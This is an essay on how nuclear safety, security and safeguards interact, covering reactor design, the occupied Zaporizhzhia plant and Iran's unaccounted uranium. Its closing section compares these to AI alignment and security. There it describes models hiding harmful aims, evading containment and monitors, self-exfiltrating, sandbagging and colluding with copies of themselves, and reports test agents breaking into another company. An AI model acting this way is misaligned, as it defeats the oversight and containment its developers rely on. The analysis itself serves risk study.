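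Safety and safeguards also affect each other, though less often. In an earthquake, a cabinet of IAEA equipment could fall onto a component the reactor needs. If an accident disables the inspectors' cameras, the IAEA may later have to establish whether anyone removed fuel in the confusion. Keeping a molten core inside the reactor vessel helps both, because it limits the release of radioactive material and leaves the fuel in one place.

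The following table compares four design features.

| Feature | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick reactor building | Holds in radioactive material | Resists attackers and aircraft | Makes it harder to remove fuel unseen |
| Compact layout | Resists earthquakes better, but may leave less room for exits | Gives guards less ground to cover, but puts targets close together | May put some areas out of inspectors' reach |
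| Sealed core that runs for years | Reduces accidents during refuelling | Reduces fuel deliveries and used fuel on site | Makes misuse and diversion harder to detect |
| Liquid fuel | Slows the reaction as it heats up, according to developers | Makes theft by insiders harder to notice | Leaves no separate items to count |

Sealed cores create a legal problem as well. A company in a nuclear-weapon state could load the fuel in its factory, seal the reactor and ship it to a country without nuclear weapons. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (2024), a conference paper, points out that the exporting country does not have to let the IAEA verify the fuel, and that inspectors may be unable to see it once the sealed reactor arrives. The exporting government could solve this by inviting inspectors to the factory before the company seals the core. But many developers are private start-ups that may not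 know their customer's safeguards agreement is stricter than their own country's.

### What Sandia's combined analyses found

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have been trying since 2015 to analyse safety, security and safeguards together. *Systems Theory Principles and Complex Systems Engineering Concepts* (2020) summarises studies of used fuel transport, small modular reactors and portable reactors.

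The transport study started with a simplified scenario, described in *Example of Integration of Safety, Security and Safeguard* (2017), in which a train derails and is then attacked. The researchers calculated the consequences of the derailment with a program called RADTRAN, simulated the attack with a combat program called STAGE, and then used RADTRAN again to calculate the consequences of the attack. Their method, dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, follows how events unfold over time, whereas an ordinary assessment largely fixes their order in advance.

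Separate safety and security analyses could easily miss the possibility that attackers would derail the train themselves and then attack it. A safety analyst would treat an attack just after a derailment as an extraordinary coincidence, and a security analyst might study only attacks on a moving train with its escort intact. The crash could also create a safeguards problem, because if it breaks the seals on a cask, the IAEA can no longer rely on them to show that the fuel is still inside.

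*Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces*, by Williams, Cipiti and colleagues, summarises Sandia's work on reactors, which found several connections between the three fields. In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel comes in thousands of small balls that move through the core. Operators measure each ball as it comes out to decide whether to put it back. Security staff also care about every used ball, because a thief could use one in a device that spreads radioactive material. Safeguards inspectors, however, could count by the canister. If, hypothetically, a canister of 2,000 balls held one significant quantity, a missing ball would be 0.05 per cent of it. A counting system that satisfied the inspectors could therefore be much too coarse for security staff.

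Molten salt reactors use liquid fuel, and preliminary research suggested that the total measurement error could exceed the amount of nuclear material inspectors need to be able to detect. Inspectors would then have to rely more on cameras and seals. The reactor's control instruments might also help account for the material, but only if designers plan for this.

The most important finding for security may be that "passive safety does not equate to passive security". Passive systems, such as cooling by natural circulation, have no moving parts to fail, so safety models may omit them, just as they may omit thick-walled tanks. A list of vital areas based on such a model would leave out equipment that an attacker could wreck. Some developers claim that core damage is 100 times less likely in small reactors than in large ones, but that figure covers accidents and is of little use in planning security.

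Passive cooling can still help the guards. If the core stays safe for many hours after an attack on its cooling equipment, outside police have time to arrive. Williams and colleagues thought that getting help to a small reactor within one hour would be challenging, but that eight hours was much more realistic. An operator might then employ fewer guards on site. This argument does not hold if attackers reach the reactor itself or destroy the passive system first.

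Sandia's evidence comes from models and work with designers, not from trials at a working plant. The transport route was hypothetical, and many of the reactors were only designs. The studies give good reasons to think that separate analyses miss things, but they do not show that a plant designed with the combined method would have fewer conflicts or cost less to protect. The researchers who judged the method better were also developing it.

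Other methods are no more developed. The SMR Regulators' Forum describes DeMuth and Badwan's work on used-fuel stores, which begins by combining the operator's nuclear material accounting with IAEA safeguards. They then integrate safety with security and, separately, with safeguards, and finally merge the results. Each time one design changes, the designers check its effect on the others. The Forum considered this and two other methods mainly conceptual and said that they offered only partial integration. It also warned that there may be too little reliable data on new reactors to base decisions on calculated risk.

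### Two links instead of three in France

France has tried to coordinate its three separate authorities without merging them or adopting a common method. Vial sums up the result as "3S = 2 x 2S", meaning that security is linked to both safety and safeguards, but safety and safeguards are not linked to each other.

The first link works through licensing and inspection. A company that wants to build a nuclear installation must describe the possible accidents, including those studied under the rules on protecting nuclear material, so the safety authority needs the security department's expertise and data. A 2021 decree, due to take effect in 2023, also required safety inspectors to pass on any findings that might matter for security. The second link is the central account of nuclear material. The decree stated for the first time that this account also serves the safeguards authority. The security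 department consulted that authority's experts on the decree and invited them to help revise the detailed rules.

Vial, writing in a personal capacity, saw no clear need for the third link. Euratom and the IAEA already require design information in their own formats, so adding safeguards to the safety application would duplicate work. It would also, in effect, make safeguards subject to a national licence, which would need an act of parliament.

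This is a sensible argument against more paperwork, but it doesn't address physical conflicts such as the cabinet in the earthquake. It is also less convincing for exports, because a foreign buyer may have to accept much wider IAEA inspection than France does. The design team has to consider those inspections even if no French official asks about them.

### Keeping nonproliferation out of security talks

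Diplomats have deliberately kept nuclear security separate from nonproliferation, the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which includes safeguards. Trevor Findlay's *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime* (2024) describes how President Barack Obama, who convened the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, chose the guests and shaped the agenda to keep disarmament out. Attempts to raise it at later summits, the last of which was in 2016, mostly failed. The IAEA's General Conference also passes a separate resolution on security each year, an arrangement Findlay calls a useful firewall.

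The IAEA's security office was originally in the Safeguards Department, but in 2002 it moved to the department responsible for safety. The move reunited it with the staff who worked on radioactive sources and separated it from safeguards. By 2024 the agency had formal mechanisms for managing the interface between security and safety, but nothing equivalent for security and safeguards. Findlay thought most member states would probably oppose integrating security and safeguards, and that security inspections had always been a "non-starter".

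The main reason for keeping the subjects apart is that nonproliferation divides governments. Countries without nuclear weapons accuse the five recognised nuclear powers of failing to disarm, and disputes over the Middle East have persisted for years. Security has largely avoided such conflicts because it is aimed at thieves and terrorists, so governments can discuss it without being suspects themselves. The yearly security resolution still takes painstaking drafting, but it always passes. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, by contrast, has not managed to negotiate anything on its agenda since 1996, and Findlay did not want it involved in security.

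There are also reasons to bring security and nonproliferation closer together. Both aim to prevent the misuse of the same material. Security has lost political attention since the summits ended, and nonproliferation gets far more. Experts in one field often know little about the other, and many groups that campaign on nuclear weapons regard security as a technical matter. Discussing the two together does not always cause disputes. The draft summary of a 2023 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty devoted four of its 122 paragraphs specifically to security and recorded no disagreement on the core issues, although governments did not formally adopt it.

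Findlay advised caution about merging the diplomatic talks but favoured more contact between technical experts, regional bodies and campaign groups. This seems right, because a quarrel over disarmament could block a resolution that pays for guards' training, and a joint resolution would not help an engineer decide where to put a camera. The engineer needs someone who understands both guards and inspectors, which the IAEA can arrange without a debate among governments. It already does so by using accounting systems to improve security and by preparing guidance on small reactors.

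### 3S by design in 2025 and 2026

That guidance is a technical report on designing small reactors for all three regimes. The IAEA held meetings on it in 2022 and was still drafting it in April 2024 (Findlay 2024). Meanwhile, the IAEA (2026) has begun preparatory work on bringing advanced designs into its future safety standards, a process with its own committees and timetable.

Some regulators already consider safeguards early in their review of new designs. Canada's regulator offers developers an optional review before they apply for a licence, and one of the review's 19 subjects covers robustness, security and safeguards together. The regulator's staff already work across disciplines to find interfaces, but the regulators reported in 2023 that integrating safety, security and safeguards would need more effort. The British regulator's early assessment of new designs now includes safeguards.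 When its computer security specialists and control engineers met to assess a design, they found that they used different words for methods that were often similar.

South Korea plans to send the IAEA a safeguards report on its SMART100 reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*. The IAEA is to check whether inspectors could account for the nuclear material, get access and verify the design. The IAEA had yet to review the report when the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute called SMART100 the first small reactor with international recognition for both safety and safeguards, so the claim was premature.

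The case for planning safeguards early is partly financial. At a seminar in March 2025, Alexis Trahan of the IAEA said that adding safeguards equipment to existing facilities could raise costs by 15 to 30 per cent, according to *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) by Design for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. The summary does not give the underlying data or say which costs she meant. Carlo Arcilla, who directs the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, was more sceptical of plans in general. He said "you can't regulate paper" and pointed out that only two small modular reactors were operating in the world.

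Faster licensing could make early planning for safeguards harder. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to send the IAEA preliminary design information only when it decides to build a plant or authorises construction. Anything earlier is voluntary. Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A company working to that deadline will answer the regulator's questions first and may put off talking to the IAEA. It could then have a licensed standard design that it is reluctant to change before its first foreign customer asks about safeguards needs, such as where to put the inspectors' cameras.

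Speed may also help by producing working reactors sooner. If the American government invited them, inspectors could test their instruments on real molten salt or pebbles, and designers could correct later models. Too few of these reactors are running for anyone to measure either effect. The NRC could reduce the risk with little effort by asking each applicant at the start whether it hopes to export the design and, if so, whether it has spoken to the IAEA.

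## 2022 to 2026: nuclear sites under military attack

Safety, security and safeguards all assume that a government controls the nuclear plants on its territory, but an invading army can quickly end that control. Normally, the government's regulator licenses the operator, its forces step in when attackers are stronger than the design basis threat, and its officials account for the nuclear material and admit inspectors.

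On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, Ukraine told the IAEA that it had lost control of the nuclear material at Chernobyl. It sent a similar report about the Zaporizhzhia power plant on 4 March and another about three smaller sites in July, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

No government expects a plant's guards to defeat an army, so the capture of Zaporizhzhia was outside the operator's security plan. Since then the main danger has been an accident, because fighting keeps cutting the power needed to cool the fuel. The war also interrupts safeguards, although Ukraine is not known to have diverted any nuclear material. Existing treaties offer little help. The 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention, for example, leaves the conduct of armed forces in an armed conflict to the law of war. In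 March 2026 Britain told the IAEA's Board that Ukraine's plants faced a risk "far beyond anything foreseen in their original design or safety planning", according to the UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026).

### The seven pillars

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi presented "seven indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in wartime to the Board on 2 March 2022. The IAEA (2022) published them after a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant during the Russian assault. The agency did not sort the pillars by regime, and the classification below does so by what each one protects.

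| Pillar | Regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact | Both | The structures hold in radioactive material and are also what an attacker would try to breach |
| 2. All safety and security equipment works at all times | Both | The pillar names both |
| 3. Staff can do their safety and security duties and make decisions free of undue pressure | Both | The pillar names both |
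| 4. Every site has secure power from the grid | Mainly safety | Cooling pumps need it, though so do cameras and alarms |
| 5. Supplies and transport continue without interruption | Mainly safety | Generators need diesel and spare parts |
| 6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work | Mainly safety | They limit the harm from a release, whatever caused it |
| 7. Staff can communicate reliably with the regulator and others | Both | Operators need to report faults and call for help |

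No pillar is about security alone, and none mentions guards or theft, which makes sense at a plant where the occupying army has taken over the guarding. The pillars also omit safeguards. According to NEI Magazine, Grossi covered those separately in the same speech, telling the Board that they were continuing under Ukraine's existing agreements.

The pillars have political weight and give governments a common way to describe the damage, but they are not a treaty, and the IAEA cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly called on both sides to implement them fully. At a special Board meeting in January 2026, the Dutch ambassador called Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid a direct violation of the pillars, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine*. That March the Board adopted a resolution on the danger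 to nuclear plants from attacks on the grid. The vote was 20 to 4, with 10 abstentions, according to *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution* (2026) by Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear power company.

### The mission at Zaporizhzhia

IAEA staff arrived at the plant in September 2022, and the agency has kept a team there ever since. It later stationed staff at Ukraine's other nuclear sites. In the summer of 2025 it had at most 14 staff across all five sites, so each person had a lot of work to cover.

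The team mainly checks the plant against the pillars and five further principles that Grossi established for Zaporizhzhia in 2023. Its members visit reactor halls, control rooms and fuel stores, watch tests of the emergency generators, and ask about staffing and spare parts. They also record military activity. In July 2025 they heard roughly 1,000 rounds of gunfire from the plant's training centre, and the next day they found bullet casings around two reactors. Later that month they measured radiation themselves to disprove rumours on social media that it had risen.

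The IAEA has made safeguards part of the same missions. Its inspectors usually serve on the technical staff in Ukraine, and the agency schedules them to be there when they need to verify an inventory or a transfer of used fuel. The rest of the time they help with safety and security. Cameras, seals and monitors send data to Vienna between visits, and in the summer of 2025 all of the data got through. The agency sends separate safeguards teams only for work the missions cannot cover, such as installing equipment.

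The occupiers decide what the IAEA team may see. In 2025 the team still could not enter the western part of the turbine halls, where it reported a military presence, and nobody gave it a sound safety or security reason. It had not seen the central warehouse since July 2024. Security personnel sometimes stopped plant staff from talking openly, and the plant's managers either called plans to connect it to the Russian grid confidential or said they knew nothing about them. The team asked to see the damage from a drone attack on the training centre but did not get permission. The IAEA therefore says it cannot fully judge whether everyone is observing the five principles.

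The team also cannot give orders. The IAEA's General Conference has called for Russia to withdraw its soldiers and return the plant to Ukraine, but Russian forces were still there in 2025. Russia's nuclear regulator was meanwhile inspecting two reactors so that it could issue its own licences for them. The UN General Assembly and the IAEA regard the plant as Ukrainian, so Ukraine's regulator is responsible for a plant whose managers answer to Russia.

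The team has probably helped most by providing reliable information and a channel between the two armies. Grossi has used that channel to arrange local ceasefires so that crews can repair power lines.

### Power, water and diesel

All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are in cold shutdown, meaning the coolant is well below boiling point. The plant generates no electricity, but its pumps must still run to cool the fuel in the reactors and storage pools.

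Water has been scarce since the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir next to the plant. Wells now supply the small ponds that cool the reactors, while the large cooling pond is slowly evaporating. If the water in the channel that feeds the plant fell below 12 metres, the pumps that cool the main transformers would stop, and the transformers could no longer supply the reactors with power. In August 2025 the plant finished a dam across the channel to keep the level at about 14 metres.

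Power has been the more urgent problem. By mid-2025 the plant was relying on one of its ten external lines. In almost four years of war up to December 2025 it had lost all external power 12 times, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. It lost it 16 more times in the next twelve months. Two of the outages were long:

- On 23 September 2025 an attack cut the last line, and the plant had been without external power for four weeks when repairs began under a local ceasefire, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025).
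- The plant went onto diesel again on 20 August 2026. The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine's occupied nuclear plant* (2026) reported that fuel was running low when the ceasefire began on 5 September. Crews restored power after 18 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

The ceasefires allow repairs but do not protect the equipment afterwards. UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that crews repaired a backup transformer during one ceasefire, but fighting had destroyed it again by late March 2026. The plant has depended on a single power line since then.

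The Zaporizhzhia plant lost off-site power for the 28th time on 25 November 2026. Four of its 19 emergency generators started, and staff soon switched two of them off to save fuel. They also turned off the heating, although temperatures were around freezing, and stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time as the coolant warmed. The IAEA estimated the diesel would last more than ten days, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

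The head of Russia's state nuclear company proposed a ninth ceasefire, to start on 5 December. Ukraine had not replied when Russian agencies reported the offer on 1 December, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026).

The reactors have been off for years, so their fuel gives off much less heat than the fuel at Fukushima did. Staff can therefore stop the pumps for a while, and they would have more time to restore cooling if the generators failed. They still need diesel, and the war can interrupt deliveries.

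Outside Ukraine, a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, and the plant needed backup diesel power as a result, according to the IAEA (2026).

### Iran's missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) says the inspection never took place because Israel's attacks began first. During the 12-day campaign, Israel and later the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

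During the bombing, the IAEA acted mostly as a safety agency. Grossi told the Board on 16 June that radiation outside the Natanz enrichment plant was normal, although there was radioactive and chemical contamination inside the site. After the United States attacked three sites on 22 June, the agency said nobody had reported a rise in radiation outside them. It depended largely on Iranian officials for these readings. Uranium is much less radioactive than used reactor fuel, so Grossi was more worried about an attack on the power reactor at Bushehr.

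Safeguards suffered far more. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, and between visits the agency used seals, cameras and measurements to keep track of the uranium, which specialists call maintaining "continuity of knowledge". Once that continuity is lost, inspectors can no longer rely on earlier measurements and have to find and measure the material again.

The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Inspectors do not know where this uranium or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium is now, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The conversion time for highly enriched uranium is days or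 weeks, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

Grossi told member states that month that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, because it lacked the evidence to tell. The uranium may still be under rubble, but inspectors cannot rule out that Iran secretly moved it. They also do not know exactly where the undamaged Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

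Inspectors visited Bushehr in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

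### The dispute over inspection data

Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, quotes Iranian officials arguing that normal safeguards are "materially impracticable" during a war. In late November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to grant access, but he has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed that inspections resume in small steps.

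Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, an article that gives no evidence for the charge. The Business Times reports that Iran accuses both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks.

The quarrel resumed in November 2026, when the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

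Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for more than 15 years, so the attackers did not need inspectors to find them. It would be harder to dismiss the worry that even honest inspectors could expose a site to attack through their future reports. If Iran told the IAEA where it was keeping the surviving uranium, that location would be the most valuable target in the country. The agency's confidential reports also leak. Reuters and Bloomberg had both seen the 13 November 2026 report on the day it went to governments.

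Iran's argument could justify delaying a visit or withholding coordinates for some weeks, but not keeping inspectors away for more than a year without agreeing to some other form of checking. Secrecy about the stock would also suit a government that was building a bomb. Iran and the IAEA could try intermediate measures, such as measuring the uranium at a neutral site, but Iran would first have to trust that nobody would attack the convoy carrying it there.

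### One team, separate mandates

In Ukraine, the same small IAEA teams handle safety, security and safeguards, and the agency covers all three in a single report to the Board. When staff visited damaged electrical substations in the summer of 2025, they assessed both the effect on reactor safety and how well the substations were protected against further attack. The war brought about this kind of cooperation faster than the long discussion about merging the agency's standards.

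The agency still applies safeguards in Ukraine under a binding agreement, but provides help with safety and security at Ukraine's request. Much of that help depends on donations from 30 states and the European Union, and in August 2025 the agency still needed an estimated €22 million to continue it until the end of 2026. At Zaporizhzhia, safeguards, safety and security work all also require cooperation from Russia, which is not a party to Ukraine's safeguards agreement.

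The IAEA has had more access to Zaporizhzhia, where its legal rights are weaker, than to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. It has no right to station safety experts at Zaporizhzhia, but Ukraine wants them there and Russia tolerates them. It has a treaty right to inspect the Iranian sites, but the government sees inspectors as a danger and keeps them out. A legal right helps the agency show that a state has broken its promises, but only other governments can enforce that right.

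Combining the safety, security and safeguards roles could make access harder. A safety expert who examines a plant's pumps and power lines learns what an attacker would want to know. If the same person is also a safeguards inspector, a suspicious government has another reason to refuse a visit. The IAEA could reduce this problem by letting a country at war admit a safety team without inspectors. In Iran, that would at least get someone into the bombed buildings to check for contamination, though it would not find the uranium.

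## Since 2025: the division between AI alignment and AI security compared

AI researchers separate safety from security much as nuclear specialists do, although AI has no treaty inspectors and few binding rules. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It defines AI security as the ability to withstand deliberate attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. Alignment is one part of AI safety in this scheme, as is reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

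They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that noise has changed something. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can calculate a new checksum to match. Bob can detect her changes only if Alice uses a code that depends on a secret key.

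Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, instead define safety as mainly protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from attackers. The two sets of definitions usually give the same result, but they differ when a criminal asks a chatbot to help with a fraud and it simply does so. Lin and colleagues would call this a security matter because the criminal means harm. For Qi, Huang and colleagues it is largely a safety matter, because nobody has broken into anything and the victims are outsiders. The nuclear terms are similarly ambiguous.

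Usage of the terms varies just as much elsewhere. Some researchers treat AI security as a branch of AI safety, and others do the reverse. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking and poisoned data, but disagreed about what AI safety covers. American funding has also followed the division. The National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded work on such defences.

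### Who has used the nuclear precedent

Qi and colleagues are among the very few who have used the division between nuclear safety and security as a precedent for the one between AI alignment and AI security. They cite the separate nuclear treaties and rules, and the call by the IAEA's advisers for the two nuclear communities to work more closely. But they discuss the nuclear case in only a few passages, alongside aviation, chemicals and power grids, and do not examine how plants handle conflicts between safety and security.

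*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four groups: the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Judging by her descriptions, none is about the division between safety and security. The closest is Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of how the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. In another, Stein and colleagues draw on the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities to consider who should audit AI models.

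The review is good but incomplete evidence that people have neglected the subject. Hatz searched for terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" and kept only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case, so she could have missed a paper that treats nuclear power as one example among several. Her references do not include the paper by Qi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues mention nuclear power once, when they summarise that paper.

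One reason for the neglect may be that the specialists seldom meet. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that nuclear security experts and AI developers had had little contact before a series of meetings in the second half of 2025. The meetings covered how criminals might use AI to attack nuclear sites, for example by piecing together a plant's layout from public licensing documents. They did not cover what AI developers could learn from how nuclear plants organise their protection.

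### Comparing the terms

The table below matches the main nuclear terms with their nearest AI equivalents. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Nuclear term | Nearest AI equivalent | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Misaligned behaviour | No person intends the harm | The model may itself pursue a harmful aim |
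| Theft of material | Theft of weights | The thief can use them out of the owner's reach | The owner still has the original |
| Sabotage | Tampering with training data or inputs | An attacker turns the system against its users or the public | The attacker may be an ordinary customer far away |
| Design basis threat | The "Security Goal" in the European Union's code | It specifies the attackers to defend against | The company defines it, not the state |
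| Safeguards | Outside verification of developers | The checker cannot simply trust the records of those under inspection | It mostly checks companies, and it lacks a treaty |

The mathematics of accidents and attacks carries over well. Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests collect examples of such requests and adjust the model until it seldom complies. In symbols, they choose the weights *w* that make

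average over typical inputs *x* of *L*(*w*, *x*)

as small as possible, where *L* measures how bad the model's response is. A defender against attackers has to make

largest value of *L*(*w*, *x*) over every input *x* an attacker can try

as small as possible. Suppose that one request in a million gets a dangerous answer. Ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker who finds the request can repeat it whenever he likes. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with sabotage.

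The comparison is weaker for theft. At a plutonium store, a missing can shows that somebody has taken material. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting what the company owns does not reveal the theft. The nearest AI equivalent of material accountancy is a record of where every copy is. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to keep a register of all devices and places that hold the weights of unreleased models, and to set up alerts for copying to a device outside their control. The register cannot list a copy made without triggering an alert. Police can weigh recovered plutonium to check whether any is still missing, but they can never be sure that they have found every copy of a stolen file.

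Outside verification serves a similar purpose to safeguards, because a developer has an interest in reporting that its model is safe. The code asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give them the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test a model after its release, and normally not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

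These evaluators have much weaker rights than IAEA inspectors. The company appoints those who test a model before its release, and it may go ahead without any if an early search finds nobody qualified and it allows for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission has stronger powers. From 2 August 2026 it can demand information, access to a model or a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That makes it more like a national safety regulator than like the IAEA. The code contains commitments for companies and would not reveal a government that secretly turned a civilian model to military use.

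### A new name in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

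"Security" here means protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, whereas the experts Axios interviewed used the word to mean protecting models from attackers. American nuclear officials caused similar confusion when they used "safeguards" to mean protection against theft.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that every harm on the institute's new list has a clear perpetrator, whereas an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid could fail disastrously without one. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) saw the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses.

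Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days after the announcement, he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this (Kyle, 2025). The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would include misalignment.

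The Center's objection therefore applies more to the announcement than to the institute's stated remit, although neither shows how the staff divide their time. The change of name is also a weak test of the nuclear comparison, because the institute researched both kinds of risk before and after it, and nobody merged or separated anything. At most, the new name shows that a government can change which risks the public associates with an institution without reorganising it.

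### One chapter for both in the European code

The European Union went further towards handling the two together. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission divides the code into three chapters, one of which covers both safety and security and concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

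That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps safety and security measures in separate commitments but puts both under one process. Safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse some requests. Security measures protect the weights against theft and unauthorised access. A company has to write a single framework for managing risk and, before releasing a model, a single report justifying the release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safety or security measures and reassesses the risk.

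That second assessment could catch a measure of one kind that weakens the other, but neither commitment requires a company to look for such conflicts, whereas section 73.58 requires American reactor operators to do so. Conflicts arise, for example, when outside evaluators need deep access to a model, because every extra person with access is another way for its secrets to leak. The code recognises this risk and calls for suitable precautions. Lin and colleagues add that making a model's workings easier to understand helps developers correct it but may also show attackers where it is weak. An emergency shutdown switch also needs protection from tampering, as the emergency oil valve at Doel did.

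A joint report also allows one person to check whether the layers of protection are independent. Suppose a company relies on three: alignment training, containment that keeps the model away from outside networks, and monitoring. With invented figures, training leaves a harmful aim in one model in 100, containment fails once in 100 attempts, and monitors miss one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is

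1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

But a model able to hide a harmful aim all through its training is probably also good at finding gaps in containment and deceiving monitors. If it gets out once in 10 attempts and evades the monitors half the time, the chance is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/2,000,

which is 500 times higher. Alignment and security teams that each report a failure rate of 1 in 100 would both be right about average models and wrong about the one that matters. Reactor engineers make the same correction for floods, though a flood does not choose what to stop.

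### The hazard as an insider

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had an ordinary security problem, an intruder in its systems, but for OpenAI the break-in was closer to an accident because it had not meant its agents to do it. OpenAI's security staff had no thief or spy to look for, while its alignment staff faced an event that resembled a hacking campaign. The incident shows that a single event can fall into both fields, but not that dividing the work caused it or that a joint team would have prevented it.

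A reactor is dangerous because of physics and does not try to evade its operators. Nuclear safety staff can therefore study the hazard while security staff study the attackers, and the two groups work together where their measures affect the same equipment. A misaligned AI model could be both the hazard and the attacker, and it would already be inside the systems that security staff protect.

The European code's section on insider threats covers sabotage by models and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. It lists sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for running models, alongside background checks on employees. This places an alignment problem in the code's security provisions.

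In 1992, NRC staff proposed relaxing some access controls because operators now screened their employees. AI developers might be tempted to make a similar exchange by loosening containment for a model that has done well in alignment tests. That would be risky, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The code asks evaluators to guard against this kind of deception, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

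Developers do have some advantages over a plant manager supervising a guard. They can record everything a model does, run it again from the same starting point, and study its internal calculations. They can also assign one model to watch another, much like the two-person rule at nuclear sites. If both are copies of the same model, however, they may share the same harmful aim, and the check could fail as the two-person rule would if a saboteur chose his own partner.

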